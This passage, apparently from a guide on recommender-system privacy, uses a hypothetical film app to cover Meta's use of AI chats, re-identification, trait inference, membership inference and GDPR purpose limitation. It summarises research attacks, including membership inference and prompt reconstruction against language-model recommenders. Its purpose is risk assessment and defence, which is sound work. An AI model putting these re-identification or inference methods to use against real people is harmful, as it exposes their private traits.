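Christy Harris, a privacy manager at Meta, told reporters that the company wanted to give people "a heads-up" and that many already assumed it used their chats this way. The linguist Emily Bender told Roytburg that chatbots create an "illusion of privacy", so people confide things they would never post. Both could be right about different users. People who had already assumed it lost little, but those who had confided in the assistant needed the warning and would have had the most reason to want a way to refuse.

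Meta could probably have offered users a choice. It already keeps conversations on unlinked WhatsApp accounts separate, and in Europe it had given people a choice about a different use of their data. Fortune's *European users' public content and conversations will be used by Meta* (2025) reported that Meta would train AI models on Europeans' public posts and comments from May 2025 unless they opted out. In *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses* (2026), Saumyaa Naidu of Open Terms Archive attributes such regional differences to regulation and enforcement. That is plausible, though Meta gave no reason in its announcement for leaving regions out and said it hoped to offer the change everywhere soon.

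The accompanying changes to Meta's privacy policies were less helpful than the announcement, because the new policies disclosed more collection but explained less of what it was for. *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) compared Facebook's new policy with the old one. The new policy disclosed that Meta also collects people's prompts, the assistant's answers and anything that others tell the assistant about a user. Meta had removed its account of what influences the Facebook feed, the links for managing the feed, and details of the information used to choose advertisements. *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* (Naidu, 2025) found that Meta had removed the details about advertisements from Instagram's policy too.

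A coalition of 36 civil society groups asked the FTC to suspend the advertising programme and enforce its existing privacy orders against Meta. According to Naidu, the change was in force in January 2026 with no opt-out, though it still excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea. In November 2026, a lawyer for Meta argued that a federal court, not the FTC, has exclusive jurisdiction over the company's $5 billion privacy settlement from 2020, as Law360 reported in *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

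In June 2026, Meta announced that it would use data it receives from other businesses, such as what someone buys on another website, to personalise feeds and its AI assistant's answers as well as advertisements (*Better Personalization and Changes to Controls for Your Activity From Other Businesses*, 2026). The change had begun to take effect by the end of July, according to eWeek's *Meta AI Expands Use of Business-Shared Data for Personalized Responses* (2026).

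Meta pointed out that it was not collecting anything new, but it also withdrew a setting that let people disconnect this outside data from their accounts. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Meta now wants to use your activity from other websites* that a remaining setting stops Meta from using the data for personalisation, but not from collecting it. That setting covers data from other businesses, and the June announcement offered no equivalent for conversations with the assistant.

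### The value of notices that few people read

Critics of privacy notices argue that almost nobody reads them. Morreale reports that Spotify's terms of service have grown to more than 10,000 words, which would take about 40 minutes to read, and most people use many such services. Reading the notices may not help much. The FTC's staff, including lawyers and technologists with privacy expertise, often could not tell from the nine companies' policies what the companies actually did. They concluded that such notice is "illusory" and that consumers "cannot truly make a choice".

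People other than users also read privacy notices. Naidu could document what Meta added, what it removed and which regions it treated differently only because the company had to publish its policies. A published statement can also be used in court against the company that made it. In September 2026, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had lied wilfully on 26 occasions, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*. Those statements concerned hate speech and misinformation as well as data privacy, so the verdict is only indirect evidence for the value of privacy notices.

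The critics are right that a long policy rarely gives users a real choice. The reply is also right, but only for notices specific enough to be proved false. If Tarn promises to delete watch histories after one year, an auditor can look for older records, but no auditor could disprove a promise to keep data for as long as Tarn has a business purpose.

Tarn can serve both kinds of reader by writing two notices. It could tell users in a line beside the chat box, "We also use what you type here to choose films for you." It could publish the inventory on a longer page, with a date on each version so that researchers can compare them. Neither notice would let anyone refuse, so Tarn would also need a switch beside the chat box that keeps messages out of the recommender.

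## Estimating what the data could reveal

Tarn's builders know from their inventory what data they hold, but not how much harm each item could do. A stranger might use a year of watch history to pick out a named person's record, and a classifier might predict that person's politics from it, even though watch history seems harmless compared with a bank statement. To judge the risk, the builders have to work out who could learn something from the data, how they could learn it, and what they would already need to know.

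### Who could learn what

*Privacy Aspects of Recommender Systems*, a handbook chapter by Friedman, Knijnenburg and colleagues (2015), sorts the risks by whether someone sees existing data or infers something new from it, and by whether that someone is the service, another user or an outsider. Applied to Tarn, this scheme gives six kinds of exposure.

| Who learns it | By seeing existing data | By inferring something new |
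|---|---|---|
| The service | An employee looks up what an ex-partner has been watching | Tarn guesses that a user is pregnant and shows her advertisements for cots |
| Another user | A flatmate sees the half-watched titles on a shared television | A user works out from "people also watched" lists what a colleague has just seen |
| An outsider | A hacker copies the database, or someone matches a nameless record to a person | A data broker obtains watch histories and predicts which viewers are ill |

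The risks in the middle column require the least skill. Friedman and colleagues point out that employees may snoop on people they know, courts can order disclosure, and liquidators may sell a bankrupt company's database. If Tarn hired another firm to produce its recommendations, that firm would hold a copy of the user profiles, and users who deleted their accounts could not check that the firm had deleted its copy. The right-hand column can grow even if Tarn collects nothing more, because a better classifier can infer more from the same records.

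### Finding a person's record from a few facts

Companies sometimes remove names from their records and treat the result as anonymous. Re-identification means matching such a record to a person. An attacker needs a copy of the records and a few facts about the person, such as films they have reviewed publicly.

A few facts can be enough to identify someone's record because most people have seen only a tiny part of a large catalogue. Suppose that 1% of Tarn's million users have watched each of four little-known films. If people chose films independently, the expected number of users who had watched all four would be 1,000,000 × 0.01⁴ = 0.01. An attacker who knows that a colleague has seen them can therefore expect to find only the colleague's record. Four hits, each seen by half of all users, would leave 62,500 candidates. In practice, fans of an obscure genre watch many of the same films,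 so more users would match, but knowing another film or a rough viewing date would narrow the search again.

The best-known demonstration used the ratings of about 500,000 subscribers, which Netflix had published without names for a competition to improve its recommender. Friedman and colleagues report that the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov could single out 99% of the records from eight ratings, even if two of the eight were wrong and the attacker knew the dates only to within 14 days. Without any dates, an attacker who knew six out of eight films outside the 500 most often rated could still single out 84% of the records. A lawsuit followed and was settled out of court, and Netflix cancelled its second competition.

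Those percentages measure how many records an attacker could single out, not how many subscribers anyone has named. The attacker still has to learn eight of a particular person's ratings, which is easy if that person posts reviews under their own name. A list of film ratings may contain nothing sensitive, but a successful match gives the attacker more facts to use on the next dataset.

Replacing film titles with numbers does not solve the problem. Many recommenders represent each film by an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that a language model computes from the film's title or description. Companies often share embeddings with outside firms, partly because people can't read them. In *Encoded but Exposed*, Beková and Alves (2026) tested how well an attacker could recover the films from their embeddings. The attacker knows which language model produced the embeddings, runs it on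 public film titles and looks for the closest matches.

With 5,000 films and embeddings made only from plot descriptions, the attacker scored between 0.69 and 0.88, depending on the language model. The score is the average of 1 divided by the right film's position in the attacker's list of guesses, so always guessing right first time would give 1 and always needing a second guess would give 0.5. Given a few of a target's ratings, the attacker could often find the target's record among the users of MovieLens, a research website where people rate films. This still worked after the researchers rewrote the descriptions to remove names, provided the attacker had plot descriptions of its own.

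### Why location identifies people faster

To identify someone from nameless ratings, an attacker has to start with a person, learn something about that person's tastes and search for a matching record. With precise location data, the attacker can start with a record and work out whose it is. The place where a phone is most nights is probably its owner's home, and a public register or the name on the doorbell may show who lives there. An address narrows Tarn's million users to one household, and the phone's weekday location will usually show which member of the household owns it.

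Other people can also observe where someone is. Most of a woman's colleagues know where she works, roughly where she lives and when she was on holiday, but few know how she rated a documentary. Her movements repeat every week, so a short log may contain the same pattern several times.

Vaguer contextual features can identify people in combination. Suppose that one Tarn user in 2,000 lives in a certain district and one in 500 owns a certain model of television. If the two are unrelated, about one user in a million fits both descriptions. On a service with a million users, those two facts may identify a single account, even without any film titles. Features that seem unrelated to location can also reveal it. *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a paper on protecting recommenders, cites an experiment that inferred a smartphone's location from its total power consumption.

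Location is also sensitive in itself. Regular visits to a clinic or a mosque suggest illness or religion without any classifier. Unlike a film rating, a location record can help a violent ex-partner find someone. Friedman and colleagues note that people seem particularly wary of "context tracking", arguably because it allows inferences they didn't expect.

These arguments rest on arithmetic and ordinary life, and they don't establish how often an attack would succeed. That would depend on how precise the positions are and how often the app records them. An attacker's chances are probably high with Tarn, which stores positions to within a few metres and has no date for deleting them.

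### Guessing a trait the person did not disclose

Attribute inference means predicting a trait that a person has not disclosed, such as gender or political views. The attacker needs some of the target's data and, in most methods, similar data from other people who disclosed the trait. A service that asks for gender at sign-up has both, because only some users answer.

Early studies found that people's tastes can reveal personal traits. Friedman and colleagues describe work by Weinsberg and colleagues, who predicted gender from film ratings with about 80% accuracy. Knowing only which films people had watched worked almost as well as knowing how they rated them, so Tarn would gain little protection by dropping ratings and keeping watch history. In another study, a model used people's Facebook likes to tell Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases and gay from heterosexual men in 88%. Some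 of the most predictive likes had no obvious connection with the trait, so builders can't remove the risk by deleting a few revealing titles.

Many weak clues can add up to a confident guess. Suppose that supporters of party A rate a certain programme half a star higher, on average, than supporters of party B, and that individual ratings spread around each average with a standard deviation of one star. If a viewer was equally likely beforehand to support either party, a rating that exactly matches party A's average raises the chance that they support A only from 50% to 53%. Ten such ratings, each of a different programme, raise it to 78% and twenty to 92%, if the ratings are otherwise unrelated.

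Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues (2013), in *Recommending with an Agenda*, showed how a dishonest recommender could infer users' traits faster by choosing which items to ask them to rate. New users expect a service to ask for a few ratings, and the service decides which items to include. The researchers extended collaborative filtering to also learn how much each trait shifts each item's ratings. A simple version asks first about the items with the largest shifts. A more elaborate one uses the answers so far to choose the next item, picking the one whose rating should leave the least uncertainty about the trait.

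The method was tested on two sets of film ratings, from MovieLens and Flixster, and on 992 Americans' ratings of 50 television programmes. With ten questions, it classified people between 3% and 20% more accurately than the alternatives, depending on the dataset. With 20 films, its accuracy was reasonably close to that of methods that used a person's entire history. The recommendations were about as accurate as those made after randomly chosen questions, so users would have had little reason to suspect anything.

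The researchers simulated the conversation by replaying existing ratings and asked only about items each person had rated, whereas real users would skip some questions. The study is now old, and it shows that a recommender could do this without giving evidence that any company did. But it qualifies the case for asking new users about their tastes instead of their age and gender. Such a quiz collects less personal data only if somebody checks how the company chose the questions and how it uses the answers.

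### Recent results on trait inference

Newer studies have looked at data that seems less revealing than a watch history. Feng and colleagues tested whether an attacker could infer users' gender and age from the list of numbers that a collaborative filter learns for each user, even though the recommenders had not been given those traits. The attacker saw every user's list and the true traits of 80% of users, and had to guess the traits of the rest.

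*When Ads Become Profiles* (Chen, Tag and colleagues, 2025) analyses data that 891 Australians donated to a research project, recording about 435,000 times Facebook showed them an advertisement from 2021 to 2023. The researchers used a general-purpose language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to describe each advertisement, guess the person's traits from each browsing session and combine these notes into a profile. An attacker using this method would need no training data from people who disclosed their traits, only the advertisements, which a browser extension with permission to read web pages could collect.

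| What the attacker saw | Trait | Correct guesses | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned numbers, MovieLens (Feng and colleagues) | Gender | 70–75% | 50% |
| Learned numbers, MovieLens | Age, three groups | 57–62% | 33% |
| Learned numbers, the music dataset LFM-2B | Gender | 62–68% | 50% |
| Learned numbers, LFM-2B | Age, three groups | 33–34% | 33% |
| Facebook advertisements (Chen and colleagues) | Gender | 75% | 50% |
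| Facebook advertisements | Age, seven groups | 41% | 15% |
| Facebook advertisements | Party, five options | 40% | 20% |
| Facebook advertisements | Income, twelve bands | 9% | 8% |

Feng and colleagues averaged the success rate across the groups, so the baseline is pure chance. Chen and colleagues compared the model with random guesses weighted by the make-up of the Australian population. Film tastes revealed age, but the music data did not, and the advertisements revealed almost nothing about exact income. A company therefore can't assume that a success rate from someone else's data applies to its own.

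The comparison for political party may also be too easy to beat. Chen and colleagues guessed the most popular party nationally for everyone and were right about only 3% of the volunteers. The volunteers' politics evidently differed from the country's, and an attacker who always guessed the most popular party among the volunteers might have done much better than 20%.

A similar doubt applies to *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026), which reports inferring traits from the recommendations people receive. On MovieLens, the best attack identified gender correctly 76% of the time. But Bhagat and colleagues counted 2.5 men for every woman in a MovieLens dataset of the same size. With that mix, guessing that everyone is a man would be right 71% of the time. The same attack identified the correct occupation out of 21 in 21% of cases, compared with about 5% for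 choosing evenly at random.

### When the trait is rare

Gender divides people into two large groups, but the traits people most want to hide, such as a particular illness, are often rare. A classifier for a rare trait can look accurate and still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

Suppose that 2% of Tarn's million users have a certain health condition. A classifier that uses watch history finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else.

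| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Do not have it | 98,000 | 882,000 | 980,000 |
| Total | 114,000 | 886,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged users have the condition. The classifier is right about 90% of all users, but a rule that flagged nobody would be right about 98%. Overall accuracy is therefore almost useless here. Tarn's builders need to know what share of users with the condition the classifier finds, what share of other users it wrongly flags, and how common the condition is.

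A list that is 86% wrong can still expose people. A person on it is seven times as likely to have the condition as the average user, which may be good enough for an advertiser or an insurer. The 16,000 people on the list who have the condition have lost some of their privacy, and the other 98,000 have a false label that they probably don't know about and can't correct. Friedman and colleagues also point out that a guess can do harm even if it is wrong, such as in insurance decisions or through discrimination at work.

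Improving the classifier does not remove the problem. If it wrongly flagged only 1% of users without the condition, the number of false labels would fall to 9,800, and 62% of the flagged users would have the condition. The 16,000 correctly flagged users would be worse off, because anyone who obtained the list would now have good reason to believe it.

### Working out whether a record was used

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a particular record was used to train it. It is possible because models tend to make more confident predictions on examples they were trained on. The survey *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025) traces the method to Shokri and colleagues' work on classifiers and describes its spread to recommenders.

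Finding out whether a person's record was used to train a model reveals little if the service trains on everybody's data. It matters more when a company trains on a selected group, such as the patients of a clinic, because membership of the group is itself secret. The attacker needs access to the model's output and must already have the person's record, or a good guess at it.

In *RecPS*, He, Gu and Chen (2025) turn the attack into a risk score that a service can calculate for its own users. They train about 500 copies of a recommender, each on a random half of the data, so about half of the copies use any given interaction, such as a person's rating of a film. They then test how well an attacker could tell which copies used the interaction from only how confident each copy is about it.

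An interaction's score is ln(TPR/FPR). TPR is how often the attacker correctly identifies a copy that uses the interaction, and FPR is how often the attacker wrongly picks a copy that doesn't. If the attacker identifies 80% of the copies that use the interaction and wrongly picks 1% of the others, the score is ln(0.80/0.01) = 4.4. A user's score is the average score of their interactions.

The researchers tested two kinds of recommender on MovieLens and on Amazon reviews of digital music and beauty products. They measured the attack by AUC, here the chance that it ranks a used interaction above an unused one. The AUC was above 0.9 in every case and about 0.99 for the Amazon data. MINER, the best earlier attack on single interactions, did much worse. Users' scores ranged from 4.06 to 4.97, which means the attacker's rate of correct identifications was typically 58 to 144 times the rate of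 false alarms.

These scores measure the risk from a well-placed attacker. The model's owner runs the test using the exact probability the model gives each item, whereas an ordinary Tarn user sees only a row of titles. The method also picks, for each interaction, the cut-off that gives the highest ratio. About 250 copies of the model were trained without the interaction, so the smallest false-alarm rate above zero is 1 in 250, and no score can go much above 5.5. Scores between 4 and 5 are therefore near the top of the scale, and they are more useful for comparing users than for measuring danger in absolute terms.

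Base rates matter here too. If an attacker with a ratio of 80 tests many candidate records, and one in 1,000 of them was in the training data, only about 7% of the records that the attack picks out will have been in that data.

A service could use the scores to decide which records to remove from training. On the digital music data, removing everything from the 5% of users with the highest scores reduced one model's success at placing the right item in its top 100 by 37%. Removing only the most exposed 70% of those users' interactions reduced it by 16%, and brought all of their scores below the original cutoff for the top 5%. One person's risk also depends partly on who else is in the data. When He and colleagues removed the most exposed users completely, the scores of between 10% and 20% of the remaining users rose slightly.

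### Recommenders built on language models

Some newer recommenders make predictions with a language model, which a company may fine-tune (train further) on users' histories written out as text. In *Membership Inference Attack Against Large Language Model-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker could tell which examples the company had used for fine-tuning.

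The attacker has 5% of the training examples and some similar examples from public sources. The attacker trains a smaller copy of the recommender to exaggerate the difference between these two groups, then classifies other examples by how the copy responds to them. Random guessing would be right about half the time. The older approach, called a shadow model, only tries to imitate the recommender.

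| Dataset | T5, older attack | T5, new attack | GPT-2, new attack | LLaMA3, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens (films) | 60% | 85% | 68% | 94% |
| Book-Crossing (books) | 54% | 87% | 49% | 70% |
| Last.FM (music) | 59% | 65% | 52% | 64% |
| Delicious (bookmarks) | 51% | 66% | 49% | 57% |

The failure of an older attack does not prove that a model is safe. On Book-Crossing, the new attack succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 54% for the older one against the same model. But against GPT-2, the new attack was no better than guessing on three of the four datasets. The models were small by current standards, so these figures are a poor guide to how well the attacks would work on the largest models.

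A company can also leave the model unchanged and put examples in its prompt, such as other users' histories with the recommendations they received. The model then reads those people's data each time it answers. *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a particular person can be detected among the examples, using six openly available language models and data on films, books and beauty products.

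One attack submits the target's history as an ordinary request and counts how many of the target's past recommendations come back. If most of the ten items match, the target was probably in the prompt. Another attack replaces part of the history with very different items. If the recommendations hardly change, the model is probably repeating an example from its prompt. Both attacks worked well across the models. Asking the model whether it had seen such a user also worked surprisingly well, until the researchers added an instruction not to answer such questions.

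The attacker in these tests already knew the target's history and past recommendations, and learned only that the company had used them as an example. For most people, that would add little to what the attacker knew. *Privacy Risks of LLM-Empowered Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a more worrying attack, which reconstructs a user's prompt from the recommender's output. Its reconstructions scored above 51% on three measures of similarity to the original text, and above 85% for one film recommender. These scores measure overlap in wording, not the share of users exposed. The film titles in the training and test data also overlapped heavily, which made the task easier.

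### Learning about one user from what others see

Collaborative filtering bases its recommendations on other people's choices, so the recommendations can reveal something about those people. Suppose a Tarn user knows five obscure films that a colleague has watched. Each film's page has a public list headed "people also watched". If the colleague watches a documentary about bankruptcy, Tarn will calculate that it is slightly more similar to all five films. If the documentary then appears on several of the five lists in the same week, the user can guess that the colleague watched it.

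Calandrino and colleagues tried this on real services, including Amazon, Last.fm and the book site LibraryThing, as Friedman and colleagues recount. An attacker needs to know some of the target's earlier items and save copies of the public lists over time. On LibraryThing, the researchers could make 58 guesses per user with 50% accuracy or six with 90% accuracy. Making only six guesses reduces the number of correct guesses from 29 to about five, but it also reduces the number of wrong ones from 29 to fewer than one.

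The attack works best on small or new sites, where one person's choice can noticeably change a list. For Tarn, with a million users, the main risk is to its least-watched titles. The researchers also described a more active version in which the attacker creates several fake accounts that copy the target's known tastes. The recommender then treats the fake accounts and the target as one another's nearest matches, so if it recommends something to the fake accounts that they have not watched, the target probably has.

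### Experiments and real incidents

Almost all these success rates come from experiments on public datasets or donated data. Several experiments also give the attacker information that an outsider would struggle to get, such as the recommender's internal numbers or the true traits of thousands of users. The Netflix study and the attack on public lists are closer to real conditions because the companies had made the information available to anyone, although the attackers were still researchers.

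Real incidents are fewer and simpler. In one that Friedman and colleagues mention, the American retailer Target began sending a teenager coupons for baby clothes and cribs, and her father learned from them that she was pregnant. No attacker was involved; Target had made the inference for its own marketing. This single anecdote can't show how often such disclosures happen. The Netflix lawsuit is evidence that releasing supposedly anonymous data can have legal consequences, but because the parties settled, it did not establish that any subscriber had suffered harm.

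The small number of known cases is only weak reassurance, because a person who pays more for insurance after a wrong guess about their health is unlikely to find out, and the firm that made the guess has no reason to announce it. Still, Tarn's builders should probably worry more about a stolen database or a curious employee than about membership inference, which takes much more skill and usually reveals less.

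For each item in the inventory, they can write down who could obtain it, what else that person would need to know, how many users it would expose or mislabel, and the worst likely result. Precise location is high-risk because a thief would need little else, every user who shares it is exposed, and the worst result is physical danger. Messages to the chat assistant need no classifier, since users may state sensitive facts outright, as one did when she mentioned her father's stay in hospital. The guess that a user has young children is harder to rate because the harm depends on how Tarn uses it. A mistake is a small nuisance if Tarn only adds a row of cartoons, but the same guess could keep someone from getting a job if Tarn sells it to an employer's recruitment agency.

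## Setting a purpose that limits the data

Tarn's builders now know that precise location is dangerous, but they still have to decide whether the recommender may use it, which depends on what the data is for. The GDPR's rule of purpose limitation requires a company to name a "specified, explicit and legitimate" purpose before it collects personal data. The company then keeps only the data needed for that purpose and checks any proposed new use against it.

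### Naming a specific purpose

Suppose Tarn's privacy notice reads, "We use your data to improve your experience." The Article 29 Working Party, the EU privacy regulators' joint advisory body before the GDPR, considered "improving user experience" generally too vague, along with "for commercial purposes" and "for advertising". Biega and Finck (2021) explain in *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* that a purpose must be precise enough to tell users something useful and to let the company work out what safeguards it needs. "Improving your experience" fails because any data might serve that purpose, including a user's contact list, their salary or a recording of their living room.

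The purpose must also be explicit, or stated in terms people can understand. It must be legitimate too, which means consistent with other laws, such as those against discrimination. A small shop can describe its purpose in less detail than a multinational, while a company that runs several services has to make the purpose of each one clear.

Tarn's builders replace their sentence with three:

1. We order the films and series on your home screen by how likely you are to finish them.
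2. We choose suggestions for you as a new user until you have watched ten titles.
3. We answer what you ask the chat assistant, during that conversation.

Each sentence describes one function of the app, so an outsider can ask whether that function needs a given piece of data. Two of the sentences also imply a time limit. Details collected to help new users are no longer needed for that purpose after ten titles, and a chat message is no longer needed for its purpose when the conversation ends.

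### Whether personalisation can be a purpose

A recommender can work without personal data. Biega and Finck point out that a service could recommend films based on cinema ticket sales, or even at random. Personal data makes the recommendations better, but they ask whether improving a service can ever be a valid purpose if "improving user experience" is not.

They think it can if the company specifies what it will improve and how it will measure the improvement. In their view, a video service that stated its purpose as "provide personalized video recommendations" would very likely satisfy the rule. The Working Party objected to vague wording, not to personalisation itself.

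The harder dispute is whether personalisation is part of the service, so that anyone who wants the films has to accept it. This matters because the GDPR requires a legal basis as well as a purpose. A company could base its recommender on the user's consent, on its contract with the user, or on its "legitimate interests" where the user's interests do not outweigh them. If the contract covers personalisation, Tarn does not have to ask for consent. The EU Court of Justice considered this argument in a case about Facebook.

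### Meta and the German competition authority

In 2019 Germany's competition authority found that Meta had, without people's consent, collected data about their activity outside Facebook and merged it with other data to personalise advertising. It decided that this broke data protection law and abused Meta's dominant position, as Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundeskartellamt* recounts. Meta appealed, and a German court asked the EU court to interpret the GDPR.

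In July 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-252/21 that Meta could rely on its contract to justify processing personal data only if the processing was "objectively indispensable", meaning that the main subject of the contract could not be achieved without it, according to *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023), a page from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. A company must show that there are no workable, less intrusive alternatives. Mentioning the processing in the contract or showing that it is useful is not enough.

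The court added that personalised content "does not appear to be necessary" for a social network, because the company could offer an equivalent service without it. It left this for the German court to verify.

Companies could still rely on the other two legal bases, legitimate interests and consent. To rely on legitimate interests, a company must tell users what the interest is, process only what is strictly necessary and show that users' rights do not override it. Users can validly consent even when a company dominates its market, but dominance counts against the company when it has to prove that they consented freely. Users who refuse should have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee".

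The ruling is relevant to recommenders because the court discussed personalised content as well as advertising. However, Barczentewicz points out in *The CJEU's Decision in Meta's Competition Case* that the question before the court concerned only data from other websites and from Meta's other services, so it is unclear whether the remark about content covers data that Facebook collects on Facebook. Tarn's income bands, bought from a data broker, are much more similar to the data in the case than the watch history from its own app is.

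Some lawyers think the court went too far. The National Law Review's *What kinds of processing are necessary for the performance or conclusion of a contract?* objects that companies usually have good reasons for personalising a service, and that regulators may now decide that an alternative the company rejected was workable. Barczentewicz adds that an alternative can be technically possible but too unprofitable to offer.

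These objections are stronger for an endless feed of short videos, where the ranking is most of the product. Tarn's subscribers can search for a film and watch it without personalised ranking, so Tarn would be unwise to rely on its contract.

### Adequate, relevant and limited

Once Tarn has set its purposes, data minimisation requires it to check that each kind of data is adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes.

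Data is relevant if it has a real connection with the purpose. Biega and Finck give the example of an online shop that asks for a full date of birth to personalise its recommendations. Unless the recommendations have "an astrological flavour", the date is irrelevant, and the shop probably wants it for something else.

"Limited" means that the company may use only the minimum data needed to achieve the purpose. If less data, or anonymous data, would give the same result, anything beyond that is unnecessary. Needing data for one purpose does not entitle the company to use it for all others.

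Data is adequate if it is good enough for the job, and this can require a company to collect more. A model trained on few people from a particular group often works badly for that group. Suppose 2% of Tarn's million users watch mainly in Estonian, and Tarn trains its model on the histories of a random 1% of all users. Only about 200 of those 10,000 histories would come from Estonian-language viewers. Tarn could increase that to 2,000 by training on a tenth of the group, which would bring the total to 11,800. The small sample would be a reason to use more of these viewers' histories, but not to collect new kinds of data about them or longer histories from everyone.

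Tarn may also need some sensitive details to check whether its recommendations work equally well for different groups. It cannot compare results for men and women without knowing some users' gender. But it could ask volunteers and keep their answers out of the recommender, since checking for fairness is a separate purpose from ranking films.

The builders then go through their six kinds of data.

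| Kind of data | Ordering the home screen | Suggestions for new users | Answering the chat assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch history | Yes | Yes, as it builds up | Yes, to leave out titles already seen |
| Ratings | Yes | Yes, if the user gives any | No |
| Age and gender | No | Perhaps, until ten titles | No |
| Precise location | No | No | No |
| Contact lists | No | No | No |
| Messages to the chat assistant | No | No | Yes, for that conversation |

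Tarn may not need new users' age and gender, because asking them to pick some favourite titles might work as well. Contact lists could also help a new user, but collecting them is much more intrusive and includes people who never joined Tarn.

Precise location and contact lists support none of the three purposes, so Tarn should stop collecting them. If Tarn later wants to show people what their friends are watching, it will need a separate purpose, and it could collect contacts only from users who turn that feature on.

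Users may also have their own purposes. Biega and Finck note that one person rates films to get better recommendations, while another does it to keep a record of what they have seen. Deleting old ratings would erase the second person's record. Tarn could store old ratings for the user without using them in the recommender.

### Schrems and the use of all data without limit

The table shows which kinds of data Tarn may use for each purpose, but not how much of each it may use or for how long. In a dispute between Meta and the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the EU court dealt with the extreme case, in which a company uses all the data indefinitely.

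In 2018, Schrems accepted Facebook's new terms, which users had to do to keep using the service. He then regularly received advertisements aimed at gay people and invitations to related events, according to SCL's *Court of Justice rules in another case brought by Max Schrems* (2024). He had never mentioned his sexual orientation on Facebook, though he had spoken about it at a public panel. Meta also used cookies and similar tools to gather data about users from other websites and apps. It argued that its contract justified the processing because advertising paid for the free service, according to Pinsent Masons' *EU court ruling considers how GDPR applies to social media networks' personalised ads*.

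On 4 October 2024, in case C-446/21, the court ruled that data minimisation forbids a company from using all the personal data it obtains for targeted advertising without a time limit and without distinguishing between types of data. The ruling covers data collected both on and off the platform, according to the official summary, *Case C-446/21, Schrems (Disclosure of data to the general public)* (2024). In its reasoning, the court called storing data indefinitely for targeted advertising disproportionate "in any event", and said the same of using all the data for advertising regardless of its sensitivity.

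The ruling mentions only advertising, but 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* explains that the court based it on data minimisation. That principle applies to every purpose, so a recommender that used all of its users' data indefinitely would be hard to defend. A court might still be less strict about recommendations than about advertising, because users benefit from them more directly.

Five of the nine items in Tarn's inventory have no deletion date, and the ruling gives Tarn a strong reason to set one for anything it keeps. The ruling doesn't specify how long to keep watch histories, so Tarn has to justify the period it chooses.

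Both rulings also affect sensitive data. The GDPR prohibits processing data about health, religion, politics, sexual orientation and some other subjects unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. In the 2023 case, the court held that this prohibition covers records of visits to websites and apps if processing them can reveal such facts about the user or anyone else. By the same logic, a message about a father's stay in hospital could count as health data even though the father has never used Tarn.

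The 2024 ruling also held that revealing something in public does not permit a company to use other data on the same subject. Schrems's remarks at the panel did not entitle Meta to process information from other websites about his sexual orientation for personalised advertising.

### Reusing data for something new

When someone proposes a new use for data Tarn has already collected, Tarn has to decide whether that use is compatible with the original purpose. The Working Party's criteria are how closely the purposes are related, what people would reasonably expect in the context, how sensitive the data is and how the new use would affect people, and what safeguards the company provides.

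Biega and Finck describe an outdoor shop that uses ratings of hiking gear to recommend more gear, and then starts selling clothes. If people's tastes in gear and clothes are related, the shop could argue that using the ratings to recommend clothes is compatible with the original purpose. By contrast, a company that collected addresses for billing is not allowed to use them to recommend products by location.

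Tarn's builders test whether two proposals are compatible with the purpose for which the data was collected. Using watch histories to rank a new catalogue of documentaries on the home screen probably is, because most users would expect it and it would affect them in much the same way. Using old chat messages to rank the home screen is probably incompatible. Although both purposes involve choosing films, people who wrote to the assistant expected an answer to a question, and some of them mentioned illness. Tarn could reduce the risk by keeping only the genre each person asked for, though that alone might not be enough.

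A company can also ask for consent to an incompatible use, but the GDPR requires that consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. In 2019 France's regulator fined Google €50 million for failing to obtain valid consent. Google had scattered important information, including its purposes, across several pages, and users had to agree to most of its terms at once. People can withdraw consent later, and Tarn might then have to retrain its model without their data.

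The GDPR also treats reuse for statistics as compatible. Biega and Finck suggest that training a model on many people's data might qualify, but using the model to make recommendations for one person would not. This argument would be risky for Tarn. Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain how to interpret it, statistical results must not support decisions about particular people, and a recommender's model is built to support such decisions. In some collaborative filters, training also produces the list of numbers used to recommend films to each viewer, so the two uses are hard to separate.

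### Proposed EU changes and a Maryland law

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but that talks on a final text cannot start until the European Parliament has settled its own. On 17 November, the topic page *Digitaler Omnibus* on the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the changes as planned. The rules on purpose and minimisation therefore remain in force unchanged.

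The member states want to keep the current definition of personal data, clarify the legal basis for using personal data to train AI, and allow some sensitive data in training with new safeguards. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) criticises their position for weakening data protection. Tarn should check the final text before relying on any new exception to train its recommender.

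The Maryland Online Data Privacy Act, passed in 2024, limits collection more directly. It allows a company to collect only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a specific product or service that the consumer requested. Sensitive data must be strictly necessary. Under many other US states' laws, the limit depends on the purposes a company has disclosed, so the company can collect more by disclosing more purposes. Disclosing more would not let Tarn collect more in Maryland, though it could still argue that its subscribers requested personalised recommendations and not just films.

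### Whether a company can write its way around the rule

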